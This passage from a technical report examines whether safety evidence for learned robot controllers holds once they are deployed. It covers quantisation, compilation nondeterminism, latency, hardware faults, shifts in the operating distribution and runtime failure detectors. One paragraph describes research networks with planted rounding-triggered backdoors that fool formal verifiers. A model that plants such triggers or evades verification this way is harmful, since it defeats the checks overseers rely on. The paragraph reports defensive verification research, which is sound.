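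For robots sold later, the Commission has to list standards again under the Machinery Regulation. In April 2026 it was reviewing about 670 existing standards and planned to add restrictions where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. ISO 10218-1 seems likely to get such a restriction, because its table of contents has no clause on machine learning. The maker of the bin-picking arm could still use the standard to justify the brakes and stop functions, but would then need other evidence for a learned person detector.

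## Whether evidence from testing holds on the edge module

Test results and proofs for a learned model usually come from a network running on a workstation. The robot runs a converted copy, with lower-precision numbers and different software, on a small computer that also runs other tasks and must meet a deadline every 50 ms. The copy is a different program even if its weights come from the same training run. The tests measured how often inputs fall in the failure set F defined earlier, but conversion replaces F with a new set, and nobody has measured how often inputs fall in that one.

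### From the trained network to the module

Developers usually train and test a network in PyTorch, a software library that runs the network one operation at a time. To move it to the module, they export it as a fixed list of operations that other software can read. They also need code on the module to crop and rescale each camera image, and this code may not exactly match the code used in testing.

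The next step is often quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026), a benchmark of quantised robot policies, measured the memory use of OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, at 15.6 GiB in 16-bit form and 5.4 to 6.5 GiB in low-bit form. The module in Yaskawa's controller has 16 GB for everything it runs.

Suppose the weights in a group lie between −0.40 and 0.40, and the module stores each as a whole number from −7 to 7, which fits in four bits. The step between neighbouring values is 0.40/7, or 0.057, so a weight of 0.10 becomes 0.114. With eight bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127 and the weight becomes 0.101. But if a single weight in the group is 4.0, the four-bit step grows to 0.57 and the weight of 0.10 becomes zero. Engineers therefore use small groups, each with its own step.

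A compiler then merges operations so that the module writes fewer intermediate results to memory. It may also time several kernels (small GPU programs) for the same operation and keep the fastest. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that compilation cut the number of kernels launched for π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, from about 13,000 to 15. Compilation also switched 32-bit multiplications to a less precise format. A faster runtime reduced precision further by running the model's 32-bit layers in 16 bits.

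### Why the order of addition matters

Merging operations and choosing kernels can change a result even if the weights and the number format stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and different kernels split it differently, which leads to different rounding errors. These errors are normally tiny, but they matter when an output is close to a threshold. If the detector reports a person at scores of 0.5 or higher, a change from 0.5000001 to 0.4999999 means it no longer reports the person.

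Xu, Tan and colleagues compiled π0.5 twice with the same settings for a Jetson AGX Thor, a current NVIDIA module for robots, and gave both copies the same 11 images. Outputs from repeated runs of one copy differed by at most 0.07, but outputs from the two copies differed by up to 2.0, which is the difference between commands to open and close the gripper. The compiler may have picked different kernels each time. Two identical modules can therefore give different outputs without any fault, so a system that compares two channels needs the same compiled file on both.

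Proofs have a related problem, because most verifiers analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden trigger that responds to rounding. One of them classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another switched between the same two scores when a GPU processed ten images at a time instead of one. All ten verifier set-ups they tried missed the precision trigger and the hardest of the order-of-addition triggers, although that order-of-addition trigger never fired in the environments tested.

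These results show that a property proved for the exact network can fail on the deployed one. They don't mean that ordinary networks behave this way, because someone has to plant such a trigger deliberately. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, from 2020, had already shown that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees.

A safety margin helps with ordinary rounding. The two-unit network in the earlier proof never went below −0.5, while the safety limit was −0.6, and 32-bit rounding would use up almost none of that 0.1 margin. Quantisation could use up much more, so the engineer should verify the quantised network itself. Szász and colleagues add that a common type of verifier gives valid bounds if it matches the deployed program's exact precision and order of addition. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of addition order, because whole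 numbers give the same sum in any order unless they overflow.

### What quantisation does to robot policies

In the best cases, quantisation has no measurable effect on success. Bukhari and colleagues tested four policies in more than 180,000 simulated episodes of LIBERO, a set of table-top tasks, and LIBERO-plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and wording. On LIBERO-plus, π0.5 succeeded 86.6% of the time in 16-bit form and 86.9% with most of its weights rounded to four bits.

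Other methods did worse, but the standard test didn't show it. QuantVLA, a quantisation method designed for robot policies, changed the score of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy by only 0.2 points on LIBERO, the standard test, but lowered it by 4.2 points on LIBERO-plus, which tests unfamiliar conditions. People are most likely to need the model to be right in those conditions. *CHASE-VLA* (2026) reports that QuantVLA caused a larger loss on a different simulated benchmark, where the score of a later version of GR00T fell from 46.5% to 29.5%. The paper's own method scored 47.0%.

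The number of bits is a poor guide to how much quantisation lowers a controller's success rate. *ActQuant* (2026) reports that one common method reduced the success rate from 96.9% to 96.1% at four bits, 91.5% at three and zero at two. But in *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured success rates from 0% to 99% for π0.5 at three bits, depending on how they grouped and rounded the weights.

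They also found that quantising a tiny part of a network can sharply reduce success. The final layer of OpenVLA-OFT has 28,672 of the network's more than 7 billion weights. Quantising only that layer, with four-bit weights and eight-bit inputs, cut success on one set of tasks from 100% to 18%. When they left that layer unquantised and quantised the other 441, success was 97.5%. The final layer of π0.5 tolerated even harsher quantisation. In one experiment on π0.5, quantising 41 more layers raised success from 7% to 70.5%, so an engineer can't predict the total effect by adding up the effects of individual layers.

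Tests on real arms also show large differences. Xu, Jin and colleagues gave a Franka arm 50 attempts at each setting. Eight-bit versions stayed within 6 points of the original's success rate. With four-bit weights, reducing the layers' inputs to eight bits as well lowered success by 18 to 40 points. *FoldQuantVLA* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of GR00T N1.7 on a Jetson AGX Orin, the generation before Thor, over 80 trials each. The version that used four bits throughout its quantised layers succeeded 80.0% of the time. The other kept some of those layers at eight bits, succeeded 92.5% of the time and took only 1 ms longer. The 95% interval for the difference in success is roughly 2 to 23 points, and the second version also used a different calibration, so the extra bits may not explain all of it.

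Success rates leave out some effects that matter near people. *QVLA* (2026) describes quantised policies that failed mostly while grasping, making contact or placing an object, sometimes because the gripper went well past its target. A trial may still count as a success if the gripper overshoots by a few centimetres, even though the same movement could hit a person's hand. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) notes that a quantised policy may need extra corrective movements even when it finishes the task.

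Quantisation can also create rare failures. In one test by Bukhari and colleagues, a single image produced an intermediate value too large for a 16-bit number, and the program crashed. The average error in the model's outputs had not indicated this risk.

These experiments are too small to show that a safety function is unaffected. The main LIBERO comparison, with 2,000 episodes per version, could only detect differences of about 1.6 percentage points or more. The person detector in the earlier safety case is allowed to miss at most 4 people in 100 million, and 1.6 percentage points is 400,000 times that limit.

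### How well results carry over between computers

Bukhari and colleagues also ran identical model files on a data-centre GPU, a smaller server GPU and a Jetson AGX Thor. Success rates were similar, and 90 to 99% of individual episodes ended the same way on all three. This is good evidence that an average success rate carries over if the file and the software stay the same. But up to one episode in ten ended differently, so a pass in a particular situation is weaker evidence that the arm will pass in that situation on another computer.

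Changing the software had a clearer effect. One 16-bit π0.5 file scored 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-plus when it ran on a different inference engine, although its LIBERO score hardly changed. About half of the gap may come from the second engine using the same random noise at every call, and the rest from differences in how it prepares images, neither of which is recorded in the weights.

### Average and worst-case response times

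If a new target arrives 50 ms late, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 5 cm towards the old one. Developers usually report a typical response time. *TurboVLA* (2026), for example, gives the median of 50 runs on a desktop GPU after ten warm-up runs, and leaves out the time needed to prepare the image and send it to the GPU. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a safety distance depends on the slowest response.

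Xu, Tan and colleagues timed 19 model configurations on a Jetson AGX Thor without optional optimisations. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Median time | 95th percentile | Travel at 1 m/s in the 95th-percentile time | Actions per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 77 ms | 79 ms | 8 cm | 30 |
| VLA-Adapter | 93 ms | 102 ms | 10 cm | 8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 250 ms | 360 ms | 36 cm | 8 |
| π0.5 | 405 ms | 426 ms | 43 cm | 50 |
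| VLA-0 | 6,293 ms | 6,310 ms | 6.3 m | 8 |

None of the 19 meets the 50 ms cycle of the bin-picking arm. But with merged kernels and four- and eight-bit numbers, π0.5 took 44 ms and GR00T N1.7 took 46 ms. However, the low-bit version of π0.5 changed some outputs by up to 0.68, about a third of the gap between an open and a closed gripper command. A maker who measures accuracy on the slower version and speed on the low-bit version has therefore tested two different controllers.

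Older modules are slower. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports that π0.5 takes 127 ms on Thor and 310 ms on Orin. Even *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a model for drones, takes 50.65 ms to produce one action on a Jetson AGX Orin, so on a strict 50 ms cycle every action would arrive 0.65 ms late.

Calculated times cannot replace measurements on the module. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) describes a policy that was tested on a desktop GPU and gives a calculated minimum of 340 ms for the Thor module. The same formula gave a minimum of 108 ms for the desktop GPU, but the measured median there was 225 ms.

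### Why the slowest response is hard to bound

For the speed limiter, an engineer can find the longest path through the code and add up the longest time each instruction could take. This method works poorly on an edge module because too many parts are shared. On Thor, the GPU and the ordinary processor use the same memory, so a program that reads a lot of data can delay the model. Generating actions is especially sensitive to this delay because memory speed already limits it. Processor cores also go to sleep while the GPU works. In the fastest version of GR00T N1.7, waking them took about a third of the time spent preparing images.

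Response time can also depend on the scene, because some models produce their output one piece at a time and need more pieces for some images than for others. Over 24 images of one task, the response time of one such model varied by 122% of its median.

A Jetson AGX Thor can run at anything from 40 to 130 W, and a lower power mode or a hot cabinet can lower its clock speed. If the clock drops by a fifth, a 44 ms inference could take up to 55 ms. Xu, Tan and colleagues took at most 100 timings of each configuration within 90 seconds, each in its own process, but a production module may run the controller alongside a path planner and a camera driver for a whole summer shift.

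A 95th percentile also excludes the slowest one in 20 inferences, which is 3,600 an hour on the bin-picking arm. Even if all 100 timed inferences met the deadline, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of late inferences would still be about 3% by the rule of three, or 2,160 an hour.

If a watchdog timer stops the arm whenever a fresh result doesn't arrive in time, the engineer doesn't need to find out how long the slowest inference takes. The engineer only has to include the watchdog's time limit when calculating the separation distance.

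A strict limit interrupts production. If one inference in 10,000 is late, the arm stops about seven times an hour. If the watchdog instead waits for two late results in a row, and lateness is independent from one result to the next, the arm stops only about once in 1,400 hours, but it travels another 5 cm before stopping. Heat and competing programs can delay many results in a row, however, so the arm would probably stop more often than that. The watchdog also checks only timing, so a wrong target that arrives on time passes.

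### Policies that act on old images

Many policies output a chunk, a series of actions for the robot to carry out before it needs the next chunk, so a slow model can control a fast arm. In its LIBERO set-up, π0.5 produces 50 actions at once, and the simulated robot carries out 20 a second. One inference takes 405 ms and supplies 2.5 seconds of movement. On Thor, 10 of the 19 configurations produce actions at least as fast as the robot carries them out.

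A model can keep up with the arm and still react slowly. If the arm carries out all 50 actions in a chunk, the last one is based on an image more than 2.5 seconds old, and a person can walk 4 m in that time. Using fewer actions from each chunk shortens this delay, but the model then has to run more often. Xu, Jin and colleagues found that carrying out 50 actions instead of the intended 10 before processing a new image lowered the success rate.

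Each chunk of actions is based on an image that is out of date by the time the chunk is ready. In *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), π0.5 takes 150 ms, or three control steps, to compute a chunk from the image captured at the start. Meanwhile, the arm either waits or continues with the old chunk. One technique for joining successive chunks takes longer to compute and doubles the delay to six steps. A simulator that pauses while the policy computes leaves out this delay, so a policy tested there may need its guard more often on a real arm.

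### Faults in memory and arithmetic

The module can also compute a wrong answer because its hardware fails. A neutron from cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory or in an arithmetic circuit, and a worn or badly made circuit can give wrong results repeatedly. The watchdog detects a crash, but the program may instead continue with a wrong number, an error engineers call silent data corruption.

The effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its least significant bit gives 0.50000006, which almost certainly changes nothing. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is likely to ruin the output. An eight-bit whole number can't change nearly as much, so quantised weights limit this kind of damage, although their step sizes may still be floating-point numbers.

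How long the error lasts also matters. A flipped bit in an intermediate result affects one inference, while one in a stored weight affects every inference until someone reloads the model. That could be 72,000 inferences in an hour.

Natural bit flips are too rare to measure directly, so researchers put processors in a neutron beam. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes such a test on an older NVIDIA GPU, at facilities where the neutron flux is 10,000 to 10 million times the level at sea level. At those levels, 15 hours in the beam equal 17 to 17,000 years of normal exposure. The researchers kept each test program short enough that a run would rarely contain more than one error, counted crashes and wrong values, and scaled the rates down. They had only one GPU in the beam, so the error bars are wide. The result doesn't apply to Thor, which has different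 circuits and memory.

In fault-injection experiments, researchers flip chosen bits in software and see whether the output changes. These experiments show which errors would do harm but not how often errors occur, so estimating a failure rate also requires experiments that measure their frequency. Many flips do no harm. For example, a flip that turns −2 into −4 has no effect after the next ReLU unit, which outputs zero for both values.

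Several checks can catch the rest:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Most flipped bits in stored data | Errors in arithmetic circuits |
| Regular checksum of the weights | Weights that have changed since loading | Errors during a single inference |
| Test image with a known output | Lasting faults that affect that image | Brief errors between tests |
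| Second computation and comparison | Brief errors, and lasting ones if the hardware is separate | Faults common to both computations |
| Watchdog | Crashes and late results | Wrong values that arrive on time |

### Safety hardware in IGX Thor

NVIDIA's IGX Thor module has many of these checks built in. Its safety island is a small processor with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs. It sits on the same chip as the main computer, but NVIDIA describes it as physically isolated. If the GPU freezes, the island can still measure how long the GPU has been silent and send a stop signal.

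The rest of the chip has self-tests for logic and memory, a watchdog for GPU programs, monitors for clock speed, voltage and temperature, and firewalls on its internal connections. These report errors to the safety island and, in the larger kits, to a separate safety microcontroller that the bare T5000 module lacks. According to NVIDIA, the main memory has full error correction without loss of speed or capacity.

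Software can divide the module further. One configuration of NVIDIA's operating system uses a hypervisor to run the AI under Linux and the safety functions under QNX, a real-time operating system. A crash on the Linux side then shouldn't stop the safety functions. The two sides still share a chip, so a maker should test whether heavy AI work delays the safety functions.

NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable" and says it developed all the chip components supported for safety use to systematic capability SC 3. A summary on its product page, labelled as AI-generated, also mentions SIL 2 as a target, but it doesn't make clear which part this covers. The robot makers' announcements concern Jetson modules, not IGX, so a buyer would have to ask which of these features a particular controller has.

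### Why a hardware certificate doesn't cover the model's errors

Like the operating system's certificate, the safety levels claimed for the hardware do not show that the learned controller's outputs are correct, because a module without faults still computes exactly what the weights prescribe, including the mistakes.

If the detector misses one person in 10,000 and ten people enter per hour, the misses amount to 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour. The earlier safety case allowed 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for hardware faults in the camera and the edge module. Eliminating those faults would lower the total from 0.0010002 to 0.001 per hour.

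### What has to stay the same

A test result applies to the whole configuration, so the maker needs a record detailed enough to reproduce that configuration. Such records can easily be wrong. Bukhari and colleagues found a published model whose documentation named the wrong original model. Xu, Jin and colleagues once left out a setting that should have quantised the inputs to some layers. The omission produced no error but made OpenVLA-OFT seem much more tolerant of quantisation than it was.

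| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | A checksum of the final file, including the step sizes, and the data used for calibration |
| Precision | The number format of every layer and its inputs, and the size of each group |
| Compiled program | A checksum of the file itself, with the versions of the compiler, drivers and inference engine |
| Use of outputs | Actions carried out per inference, random noise settings and watchdog limit |
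| Module | Exact type, power mode, cooling, temperature range and other programs |
| Camera | Resolution, exposure, frame rate, lens position and the code that prepares images |

The maker should compile once and install the same file on every module of the same type. Compiling separately for each robot could produce slightly different models across the fleet, as happened with the two copies of π0.5. If any item changes, someone has to repeat the tests or show why the old results still apply, just as after retraining.

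### An experiment on how much evidence carries over

The safest course is to run the acceptance tests on the production module. If a maker wants to reuse results from a workstation, a paired replay would show how well they apply to the module. Testers feed the same recorded images to both computers and count the cases in which the module misses a person whom the workstation detects. As with simulators, the module's failure rate is at most the workstation's failure rate plus the probability that only the module fails.

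A replay takes much less work than testing in a real cell, because the recordings already exist and nobody has to check a recording for people unless the two computers disagree. If a recorded entry lasts five seconds, 100 modules can replay 3 million entries in about 42 hours. If those entries are varied and independent, and none shows a disagreement, conversion adds at most one failure per million entries, with 95% confidence. This bound rules out a large effect, but it is 25 times the detector's whole allowance of 4 in 100 million.

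Testers should run the modules in their real cabinets, in the hottest conditions allowed, in the production power mode and with all the other programs running. They should deliver images at the camera's normal rate and count late results as failures unless the watchdog would stop the arm in time.

When a model chooses motions, each motion changes the next image, so a replay isn't enough to test it. The testers would have to connect the module to a simulator that keeps running while the model computes, start the workstation and the module from the same scenes, and compare how often each one needs the guard. Bukhari and colleagues' comparison across three GPUs comes close to this design, but it used at most 372 episodes per version on each GPU and counted completed tasks, not dangerous movements.

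## Whether the tested distribution matches the factory, and for how long

If a replay shows that the edge module gives the same answers as the workstation, the test results apply to the program inside the robot, but only for situations like the ones the testers chose. The failure probability P_D(x ∈ F) also depends on the operating distribution D, which the factory determines and which varies by site and month.

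### One model with two failure rates

Suppose the bin-picking model fails to pick up a part in 0.1% of attempts under even light, 1% in shadow, and 10% when low sun glares off the metal. If the testers worked mostly under even light but the factory has a skylight, the model would probably fail more often in the factory than it did in testing.

| Light | Failure rate | Share of tests | Contribution | Share in the factory | Contribution |
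|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Shadow | 1% | 15% | 0.15% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Glare | 10% | 5% | 0.50% | 20% | 2.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.73% | 100% | 2.35% |

The failure rate more than triples, although nobody has changed a single weight. In symbols, if condition k has failure rate p_k and makes up a share w_k of all picks, then

p = the sum of w_k × p_k over all conditions

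A data sheet that lists a rate of 0.73% but omits the tested mix is of little use to a buyer, whose own rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

### Writing down the domain and the profile

An engineer who wants to apply test results to a particular cell needs an operating domain, which sets the limits within which the robot may run, and an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each condition inside those limits. For the bin-picking cell, they might look like this (the figures are invented):

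| Condition | Operating domain | Operational profile | Check during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the bin | 200 to 2,000 lux | Even 50%, shadow 30%, glare 20% | Light sensor, and a count of overexposed pixels |
| Parts | 40 listed part numbers, dry, up to 2 kg | Share of each part in last year's orders | The order system blocks unlisted parts |
| Layout | Bin within 20 mm of its marks, camera in its original mount | Bin positions measured at each change | Reference marks in the camera's view |
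| People | Trained adults on foot, at most two at a time | Ten entries an hour, with posture and load | Badge reader at the gate |

Each limit has to be something that a sensor or a person can check. "Good lighting" isn't, but a range in lux is.

The integrator could build the profile by saving images at random times for several weeks, sorting them by condition and counting them. Two weeks in June would miss the low winter sun. Counting each condition separately can also mislead. If there is glare 20% of the time and 10% of the parts are polished, polished parts in glare make up 2% of picks when the two are unrelated, but 10% if the polished parts always arrive during the morning glare.

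Narrowing the domain can lower the failure rate without retraining. If the arm stops whenever there is glare, the remaining picks are 62.5% in even light and 37.5% in shadow, and the failure rate falls from 2.35% to 0.44%. However, the arm loses a fifth of its working time unless someone fits a blind to the skylight to block the glare.

### Reweighting old results for a new site

An engineer can also use the profile to reuse tests run elsewhere. Suppose the testers made 10,000 picks: 8,000 in even light with 8 failures, 1,500 in shadow with 15, and 500 in glare with 50. Dividing all the failures by all the picks gives 0.73%. Weighting each condition's failure rate by its share in the factory gives 2.35%. The weighted rate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.55 percentage points, nearly twice what 10,000 picks in the factory's own mix would have given, because only 500 of the tests were in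 glare, where most of the failures occur.

The same correction applies to a test with no failures. If all 10,000 picks had succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for the test mix. But any failures the test missed could all occur in glare, where 500 successful picks would give an upper bound of only 0.6%. Glare makes up 20% of the factory's picks, so the bound for the factory would be 0.12%, four times as high.

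Reweighting assumes that, under a given condition, the model fails equally often at both sites. A lamp in a test cell and the sun on a wet floor may both count as glare, yet the model may handle one much better than the other. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer tests in each.

Reweighting can't correct for a condition that isn't on the list. If a share u of situations falls outside every listed condition, the model might fail in all of them, so the safe bound is the reweighted bound plus u. An extra 0.1% may not matter for picking parts, but it matters a great deal for the person detector in the earlier safety case, which may miss at most 4 people in 100 million. A cell that runs around the clock has about 87,600 entries a year, so a single entry a year under an unlisted condition, such as a visitor in a reflective suit, adds 1 in 87,600 to the bound, nearly 300 times the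 miss rate the detector is allowed.

Engineers can at least estimate u, the chance that the next situation will be of a new type. They sort a random sample of recorded situations into types, count the types that occur only once, and divide that count by the sample size. This is the Good–Turing estimate. If 12 types occur only once among 10,000 situations, the chance is about 0.12%. The estimate applies only to the months sampled, and it works only if the people sorting notice what is unusual about an image.

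### How a robot changes its own inputs

A model that chooses a robot's motions partly determines its own inputs, because each movement changes the next image, whereas a person detector has little influence on who walks up to the arm. Gao and colleagues treat this feedback loop as basic to physical AI and point out that reaching for an object can hide it from the camera.

Suppose a model outputs 100 targets during a five-second pick and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong while the gripper is in positions covered by the training data. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, the average pick contains 0.1 wrong targets. If instead the first mistake moves the gripper to a position absent from the training data, and every later target in that pick is also wrong, the average rises to about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second.

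Real policies fall between these extremes, and replaying recorded images can't show where a given policy falls. Kim and colleagues warn that a robot can look competent at every step of a long task while small early errors build up and cause harm only at a later contact.

Repetition adds to the problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, trained a KUKA arm to turn a nut with a wrench, which requires repeatedly fitting the wrench onto the nut. They note that overall success falls sharply over many repetitions even when a single attempt works more than 90% of the time. At 90%, the probability of ten successes in a row is 35%. Failures began when the wrench stuck, the nut turned out of line, or the starting position was unfamiliar. When a second network detects signs of failure, the arm lifts the wrench and tries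 again.

Feedback also affects the definition of the failure probability. If x is a single image, D depends on the policy, so a retrained policy has a new D as well as a new F. It is better to let x be everything the policy doesn't control, such as the starting heap, the light and the people, and to count a failure anywhere in the run that follows. A policy that takes the easy parts first leaves the awkward ones at the bottom, so tests that start each pick with a fresh heap will make it look better than it is.

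### Robot policies in altered scenes

In experiments, altering the scene has large effects whose direction is hard to predict. Ahmed and colleagues had two simulated policies lift an object, first alone and then beside another of the same shape but a different colour. Adding the second object lowered one policy's success rate from 92% to 50% and raised the other's from 68% to 80%. The demonstrations had been recorded with the second object present, so it wasn't new to either policy. The policy that improved also succeeded in 40% of one batch of 60 clean trials and 70% of another batch of 100. That gap is too wide for chance alone, so some difference between the batches must have affected the results, although both were meant to match the training conditions.

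In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered scenes for two real arms working together. One policy had learned to clean up a spill with white and grey towels, and it typically failed with a green one. Another typically failed to fold a red towel that started out crumpled with a blue spatula next to it. In simulation, the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm mid-run, as if someone had bumped it. The policies on the real arms were more sensitive to the altered scenes than the simulated policies were to the raised camera.

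Some current policies tolerate a good deal of change, as π0.5 did in the simulated LIBERO-plus tests. But the lighting example requires a separate failure rate for each condition, measured on the arm that will do the work, and none of these experiments provides that.

### Detecting failures as they happen

Even if nobody can list every unfamiliar situation in advance, the robot might detect one when it occurs. Throughout a run, a runtime failure detector scores how much the run differs from past successes, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Most of the recent detectors learn only from successful runs, because failures are dangerous to stage and too varied to collect.

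In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a detector that combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the images are by comparing the outputs of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its outputs on successful runs. Their outputs are similar on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. The second score measures how uncertain the policy is. FIPER samples many possible movements from the policy for the same image. These may fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, but a wide scatter suggests that the policy is uncertain. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores stay high, because a policy can often handle a new scene.

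### What 99 good runs guarantee

The usual way to set the threshold is conformal calibration. The tester records N successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from smallest to largest. For a false-alarm target α, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, give the position of the threshold in the sorted list:

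(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and a target of 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest peak. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability is 5%. This result does not depend on how the score works.

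Huang, Cai and colleagues used 19 runs per task, so the threshold is the highest peak. With fewer than 19, the formula can't give a 5% false-alarm rate. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs that someone might have recorded. For one set of 99, the true false-alarm rate will usually lie between 2% and 10%, and for a set of 19 it could be as high as 18%.

A 5% false-alarm target is too loose for a fast arm, because at 720 picks an hour it allows 36 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift requires a target of 1 in 5,760, which takes at least 5,759 successful runs to calibrate. The arm could collect those runs in a single shift, but they would represent only that shift.

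FIPER's guarantee doesn't limit how many failures it misses. A detector that ignored the camera and flagged 5% of runs at random would also meet the 5% target for false alarms, but it would catch only 5% of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues acknowledge that their bound concerns how well FIPER recognises successes, and that a bound on misses would require examples of failures.

### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

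Huang, Cai and colleagues calibrated the same kind of failure detector in the same way for two cameras on a surgical robot. The detector learns how the image should change after each commanded movement. It caught nearly all the failures with the camera on the robot's wrist, but fewer than half with the fixed camera.

| Detector | Threshold | Failures caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
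| Römer, Kobras and colleagues | Constant, with the false-alarm bound | 59% | 13% |
| Römer, Kobras and colleagues | Varies during the run, with the bound | 72% | 16% |
| Römer, Kobras and colleagues | Varies during the run, without the bound | 91% | 35% |
| Huang, Cai and colleagues, wrist camera | Constant, with the bound | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Huang, Cai and colleagues, fixed camera | Constant, with the bound | 46.2% | 0% |

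The two groups used different robots and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank their methods. FIPER's target false-alarm rates averaged 5.5%, but it flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs at the thresholds the bound applies to. The tests included successful runs in altered scenes, which the bound doesn't cover.

The 95.6% detection rate also depends on the mix of failures tested. Of the 320 failures in the surgical tests, the researchers caused 230 deliberately, for instance by opening the gripper or freezing the camera image. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of these but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced by itself, which is the kind that mostly occurs in a factory.

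The wrist-camera detector's alarms also came late. When it caught a failure, the alarm came an average of 0.98 s after the failure began, and 3.44 s after when the object had started in an unusual place. The bin-picking arm can travel nearly a metre in 0.98 s, so such a detector may save a pick but can't replace the scanner.

Work on factory-like tasks has reached a similar level. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, track the positions of objects instead of analysing whole images. They argue that image-based detectors react to harmless changes of light and background, while detectors that monitor only the arm's motion can't detect when it has picked up the wrong object. On sorting waste from a moving belt, one version of their method flagged 81.8% of the time steps in which something was wrong and 20.1% of the normal ones. It tracks only the centre of each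 object, so it can't detect that a part is in the right place but the wrong way round.

The alarm rates that Rolland and colleagues measured differed widely from the levels they set. At a setting of 5%, the detector flagged 0.2 to 3% of normal steps, and at 99% it flagged 10 to 15%. Part of the gap may arise because the setting applies to whole runs rather than individual steps. They used a simpler threshold than the formula above and call the resulting level approximate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise sets each threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the peaks, which accepts an alarm in roughly one good run in ten.

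### When new runs stop resembling the old ones

The conformal proof no longer applies once new runs come from a different source than the calibration runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect. Their best detectors scored about 74% on real arms, averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. When they changed the starting conditions but kept the old thresholds, most detectors did worse and sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. The simulated camera bump had a smaller effect. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but it requires successful runs from those conditions, and none are available on the first day.

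A change that the score doesn't reflect is more dangerous than a flood of false alarms, which at least alerts the operator that something has changed. FIPER computes its unfamiliarity score from the policy's internal summary of the image. If that summary leaves out the difference between grey overalls and a grey floor, both the policy and the detector will miss it. Liu and colleagues avoided conformal methods because friction and bending differ too much between their simulator and the real arm. Kim and colleagues list intervention triggered by a robot's uncertainty among the immature parts of the field.

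### Wear, new parts and seasons

Even a perfect match between the tests and the factory doesn't last. The rubber on the gripper wears smooth, so a grasp that used to hold now slips. A supplier changes the coating on a part. Dust settles on the lens, and the company buys new overalls for its workers. These changes alter p, while the controller's weights stay frozen.

A large fleet can't collect evidence about every such change quickly. More arms shorten the wait for rare events, but not for seasonal changes. A fleet of 1,000 arms needs 125 days to accumulate 3 million hours, and if those days run from March to July, none of the hours includes low winter sun.

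Monitoring is practical for events that happen often enough to count. In the earlier design with a model and a guard, the model may need the guard once in 100 hours. If a worn gripper tripled that rate, the guard would act about nine times in 300 hours instead of three. An engineer who investigates when the guard acts eight or more times in that period has a 68% chance of noticing the change, and about a 1% chance of investigating when the rate has not changed. Pooling the counts from 1,000 arms reveals within hours a change that affects them all, but it hides one worn gripper, so the maker also needs a count for each arm.

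### Whether an update resets the evidence

Retraining is the most abrupt change. Bouvier (2026) notes in *The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust* that software updates can change how AI products behave, which makes safety validation harder. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of failure-free hours unless someone can justify keeping it. Others object that much is already known about a new version made from the same data and process, and that restarting the count each time would discourage makers from fixing known faults.

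When a person detector is updated, the old test result no longer applies, but most of the work behind it can be reused. If the maker has 3 million recorded entries with the true positions of the people, computers can run the new version on all of them within days. If the new version misses no one, the bound is the same as before, about one miss in a million entries. The recordings lose their value as a test if developers train on them. They lose some of it if developers try 20 versions and release whichever one passes, because that version may have passed by luck.

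For a model that chooses motions, the recordings are much less useful, because they show only the positions the old policy reached. The evidence about the guard still applies, as long as the new model doesn't trigger it in new ways.

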